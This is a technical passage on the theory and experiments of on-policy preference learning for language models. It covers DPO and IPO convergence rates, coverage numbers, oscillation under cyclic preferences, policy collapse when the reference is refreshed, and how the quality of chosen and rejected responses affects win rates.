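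*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of finite data. In each round, the algorithm draws $n$ pairs from the current policy, labels them and finds the exact minimiser of the DPO loss on that batch alone. The policy is log-linear, and its parameters stay within a ball of radius $R$ around those of the reference policy.

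Suppose the reference policy writes A once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise B, while the ideal policy writes each half the time. With $\beta=0.1$, this corresponds to annotators preferring A 67 per cent of the time. In a batch of 10,000 pairs from the reference policy, only about 20 contain both A and B, and the log-probability ratio estimated from them has a standard deviation of 4.7. If the resulting policy writes A 10 per cent of the time, the next batch contains about 1,800 such pairs, and the standard deviation falls to 0.5. A third batch brings it to about 0.3. If all 30,000 pairs came from the reference policy, the standard deviation would be 2.7.

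For general features, Kim, Yun and colleagues compare the features' covariance matrices under the current policy and the ideal policy. The coverage number is the smallest $C$ for which $C$ times the current policy's covariance is at least the ideal policy's in every direction. In the example, it is 250 for the reference policy and 2.8 once the policy writes A 10 per cent of the time.

Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage number among policies whose parameters lie within distance $r$ of the ideal ones. If the current policy is within $r_k$, the next one is, with high probability, within

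$$r_{k+1}\approx\text{constant}\times\sqrt{\frac{C(r_k)}{n}}.$$

A better policy has a lower coverage number, so its next batch gives a smaller error. If $n$ exceeds a multiple of $C(R)$, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a limit that depends on $n$ but not on the initial coverage.

Their lower bound for offline learning uses a reference policy and a set of targets chosen to make learning hard. With rewards of bounded size, any method that samples only from this reference policy needs on the order of $C(R)/\epsilon^2$ comparisons for a parameter error of $\epsilon$. On-policy DPO needs about

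$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\ C(R)\log\frac R\epsilon\right),$$

apart from other logarithmic factors. For $R=10$, $C(R)=22{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, with all constants set to one, this means 2.2 million comparisons offline and about 100,000 on-policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues describe the separation as exponential, but that refers only to the factor multiplying $C(R)$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, both totals grow like $1/\epsilon^2$, and their ratio stays near $C(R)/R^2$, or 220 here.

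The explicit constants are far less favourable. For 100 features and an error that halves each round, the required batch size is more than 100 million times $C(R)$, before including a logarithmic factor. The result is therefore evidence for the mechanism, but not a guide to batch sizes. The batch size needed for progress is proportional to $C(r)/r^2$, which is large at the start because coverage is poor and large again at the end because high precision requires many comparisons. Kim, Yun and colleagues suggest collecting more comparisons at both stages.

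They also propose a two-round method that draws half of each batch from a fixed design, chosen to limit the largest prediction error over all responses. The sample size it needs does not depend on the initial coverage, but computing the design requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt.

Both methods assume exact minimisation of the loss in every round. The loss is convex for log-linear policies, so gradient descent could come close to the minimum, but the theorem does not account for the number of steps this would take. Gradient descent is also slow on a batch with few informative pairs, because the curvature is small in the directions that those pairs determine.

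In a summarisation experiment, a Pythia model improved over five on-policy rounds, while offline DPO on the first round's data levelled off early and then got worse. On AlpacaEval 2, three on-policy rounds with Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave length-controlled win rates of 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for three passes of offline DPO. These comparisons match the number of passes but not the number of labels, because each on-policy round collects new labels. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the extra labels rather than from on-policy sampling.

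The assumption that the policy class contains the ideal policy matters more in repeated training than in a single round. In the earlier example, the policy can only tilt its output towards shorter or longer answers, but the medium answer is best and the long one worst. With the original data, the minimiser was $\theta\approx0.83$, which favoured the long answer. If we sample the next comparisons from this policy and minimise the population loss exactly, the new minimiser is about $-8.5$, which almost always gives the short answer. The next minimiser is 10, which almost always gives the long answer. After that, the minimiser alternates between about $-20$ and 10.

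When the policy writes mostly short answers, nearly all comparisons of different answers are between short and medium ones. Medium usually wins, so $\theta$ rises and the policy overshoots to long answers. Medium then beats long, and $\theta$ falls again. The preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and every round has a convex loss, a unique minimiser and unlimited labels, but the sequence of $\theta$ values does not converge.

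### Cycles and collapse

Cyclic preferences can cause oscillation even when the policy is unrestricted. Chen and colleagues analyse repeated IPO updates of the form

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\exp\big(p^*(y\succ\mu_t)/\tau\big),\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is the share of responses drawn from the current policy, with the rest drawn from a fixed distribution $\pi_0$. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how closely the reference policy follows the current one. When $\alpha=0$ the reference stays fixed, and when $\alpha=1$ each round's policy becomes the next reference. Each update is the exact population solution, so it has no sampling or optimisation error.

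Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\frac12+a$, and both $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_0$ are uniform. The uniform policy is then a fixed point, but nearby policies move away from it and keep oscillating if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2}>1.$$

With preference rates of 0.8, a fixed reference and fully on-policy sampling, this happens when $\tau$ is below 0.17. At $\tau=0.1$, a policy that always writes A is followed by one that writes C 95 per cent of the time, and then by one that writes B 93 per cent of the time. If at least 43 per cent of the responses come from the uniform distribution, the fixed point becomes locally stable again.

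Chen and colleagues also prove that the updates converge to a unique policy, from any start and for any preferences, if

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\,\|P-\tfrac12\|_2<1.$$

Here $P$ is the matrix of preference probabilities and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is its largest singular value after subtracting one half from every entry. In the cyclic example with $\alpha=0$ and $\lambda=1$, the condition requires $\tau$ above 0.26. Neither theorem covers values of $\tau$ between 0.17 and 0.26.

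With strongly transitive preferences, the danger is that the policy concentrates on one response. At $\alpha=1$, it converges to always writing the top response if preferences satisfy a slightly stricter version of strong transitivity. In the two-response example with $\tau=0.1$, each IPO round adds 3 to the reference's log-probability ratio of A to B, regardless of the sampler. The policy therefore stays at 95 per cent A with a fixed reference, but at $\alpha=1$ the log ratio grows by 3 every round without limit.

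For $\alpha$ below 1, any fixed point of the update is also a fixed point of the update that keeps the original reference policy and uses the smaller penalty $\tau(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the ratio settles at 6 and A has a probability of 99.75 per cent. Partly refreshing the reference therefore weakens the KL penalty, even though $\tau$ stays the same.

The main results concern IPO, but Chen and colleagues report the same qualitative behaviour for DPO. In the cyclic example, if nearly all sampled responses are A, DPO's margin for C over A approaches $\log4$. At $\beta=0.1$, this makes C about a million times as likely as A, a larger swing than with IPO.

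One experiment iterated the IPO formula, without training a language model, on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several attributes. The preference probability for each pair among four responses came from the difference in their scores on a randomly chosen attribute. This gave 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, though the random choice of attributes may have created some of the cycles. Over 3,000 updates, the cyclic cases oscillated more strongly on average as $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\tau$ increased, and the transitive cases became more concentrated.

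A method that refreshes its reference can converge and collapse at the same time. Kim, Bai and colleagues consider a policy whose response is a normally distributed number. The reward is highest at a target that depends linearly on the prompt. Each round uses the previous policy as reference and minimises the population loss exactly. After $t$ rounds, both the error in the mean and the variance have shrunk by the factor

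$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+2t\sigma_0^2},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the starting variance. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\sigma_0^2=1$, this is about 5 per cent after one round and 1 per cent after five. The policy converges to the reward-maximising answer, but it also stops producing anything else. That is desirable if only one answer is correct, but not if the aim is the KL-regularised ideal policy for the original reference.

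Kim, Yun and colleagues make the same criticism of REBEL, which fits differences in reward-model scores and uses the previous policy as its reference. If each round is exact, $k$ rounds give a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, which concentrates on the responses with the highest reward as $k$ grows. In their experiment, REBEL's length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8 per cent in the third round and fell to 42.9 per cent by the fifth. A version that subtracts some of the reward already learned reached 44.1 per cent in the fifth round.

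The next table compares the assumptions behind these results. Only the results of Shi and colleagues describe individual gradient steps.

| Result | Labels per round | Gradient | Solution in each round | Policy class | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, exact gradients | Unlimited | Exact | One gradient step | Tabular | All margins, at a linear or quadratic rate |
| Shi and colleagues, noisy gradients | Enough to keep the noise below 1/576 | Noisy | One gradient step | Tabular | Margins, to within 14 times the noise scale |
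| Kim, Yun and colleagues | Finite, above a coverage threshold | Not analysed | Exact minimiser | Log-linear, containing the ideal policy | Parameters, linearly in rounds, down to a limit set by the batch size |
| Chen and colleagues | Unlimited | Not analysed | Exact minimiser | Tabular | The policy, if updates are weak enough |
| Kim, Bai and colleagues | Unlimited | Not analysed | Exact minimiser | Normal distribution with a linear mean | The mean to the target and the variance to zero |

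### The quality of chosen and rejected responses

New samples can also change how good the compared responses are. In the same normal model, Kim, Bai and colleagues compare a pair of independent draws with a pair in which one response is the best of $K$ draws. When the policy's mean is three standard deviations from the target and $K$ is large, selecting the best response makes the loss about five times as curved as it is with independent draws. Near the target, selection reduces the curvature to at most three quarters of its value with independent draws. Best-of-$K$ sampling should therefore help most when the policy is still poor.

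The language-model experiment replaced the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples, as scored by a reward model. The resulting model won 52.7 per cent of comparisons against a model trained with ordinary DPO. A second round, using samples from the improved model, produced a model that won 58.6 per cent against ordinary DPO but only 52.1 per cent against the first-round model.

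Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of chosen and rejected responses separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts, each with five responses that a reward model had ranked from best to worst. When the worst response was always the rejected one, improving the chosen response from a low-ranked one to the best raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent. When the best response was always the chosen one, changing the rejected response only varied the win rate between 33.6 and 36.5 per cent.

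These comparisons change both the quality of the two responses and the gap between them, so a further experiment tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with identical chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

The population optimum does not explain this asymmetry. When chosen and rejected responses are independent, the optimum depends on the ratio of their probabilities, as in the earlier example with a strong and a weak model. Doubling a response's frequency among the chosen responses therefore has the same effect as halving it among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that changing the rejected responses matters little if the change affects only responses that are rare among the chosen ones.

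The rejected responses matter in a different way if they come from the current policy while the chosen ones keep a fixed distribution $p_+$. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own samples. For small $\beta$, the rejected responses therefore almost drop out of the DPO gradient, and Pan and colleagues conclude that training approximates supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. For a tabular policy, the exact stationary point is

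$$\pi(y)\propto p_+(y)^{1/(1+\beta)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

In the example with a strong and a weak model, the ideal policy at $\beta=0.1$ writes A almost every time. Drawing the rejected responses from the current policy instead of the weak model lowers that rate to 57 per cent, close to the strong model's 60 per cent.

The experimental results agree with the approximation. On UltraFeedback, this form of on-policy DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 37.6 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. On a second dataset, the two methods scored 19.0 and 18.7 per cent, respectively.

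Mixing a small share of on-policy responses into a fixed dataset also helped, but the gain was larger when the chosen responses were of high quality. In that case, a 10 per cent share raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent, and a 20 per cent share raised it to 39.2. When the chosen responses were of low quality, the same shares raised it from 25.8 per cent to 27.7 and 27.4 per cent.
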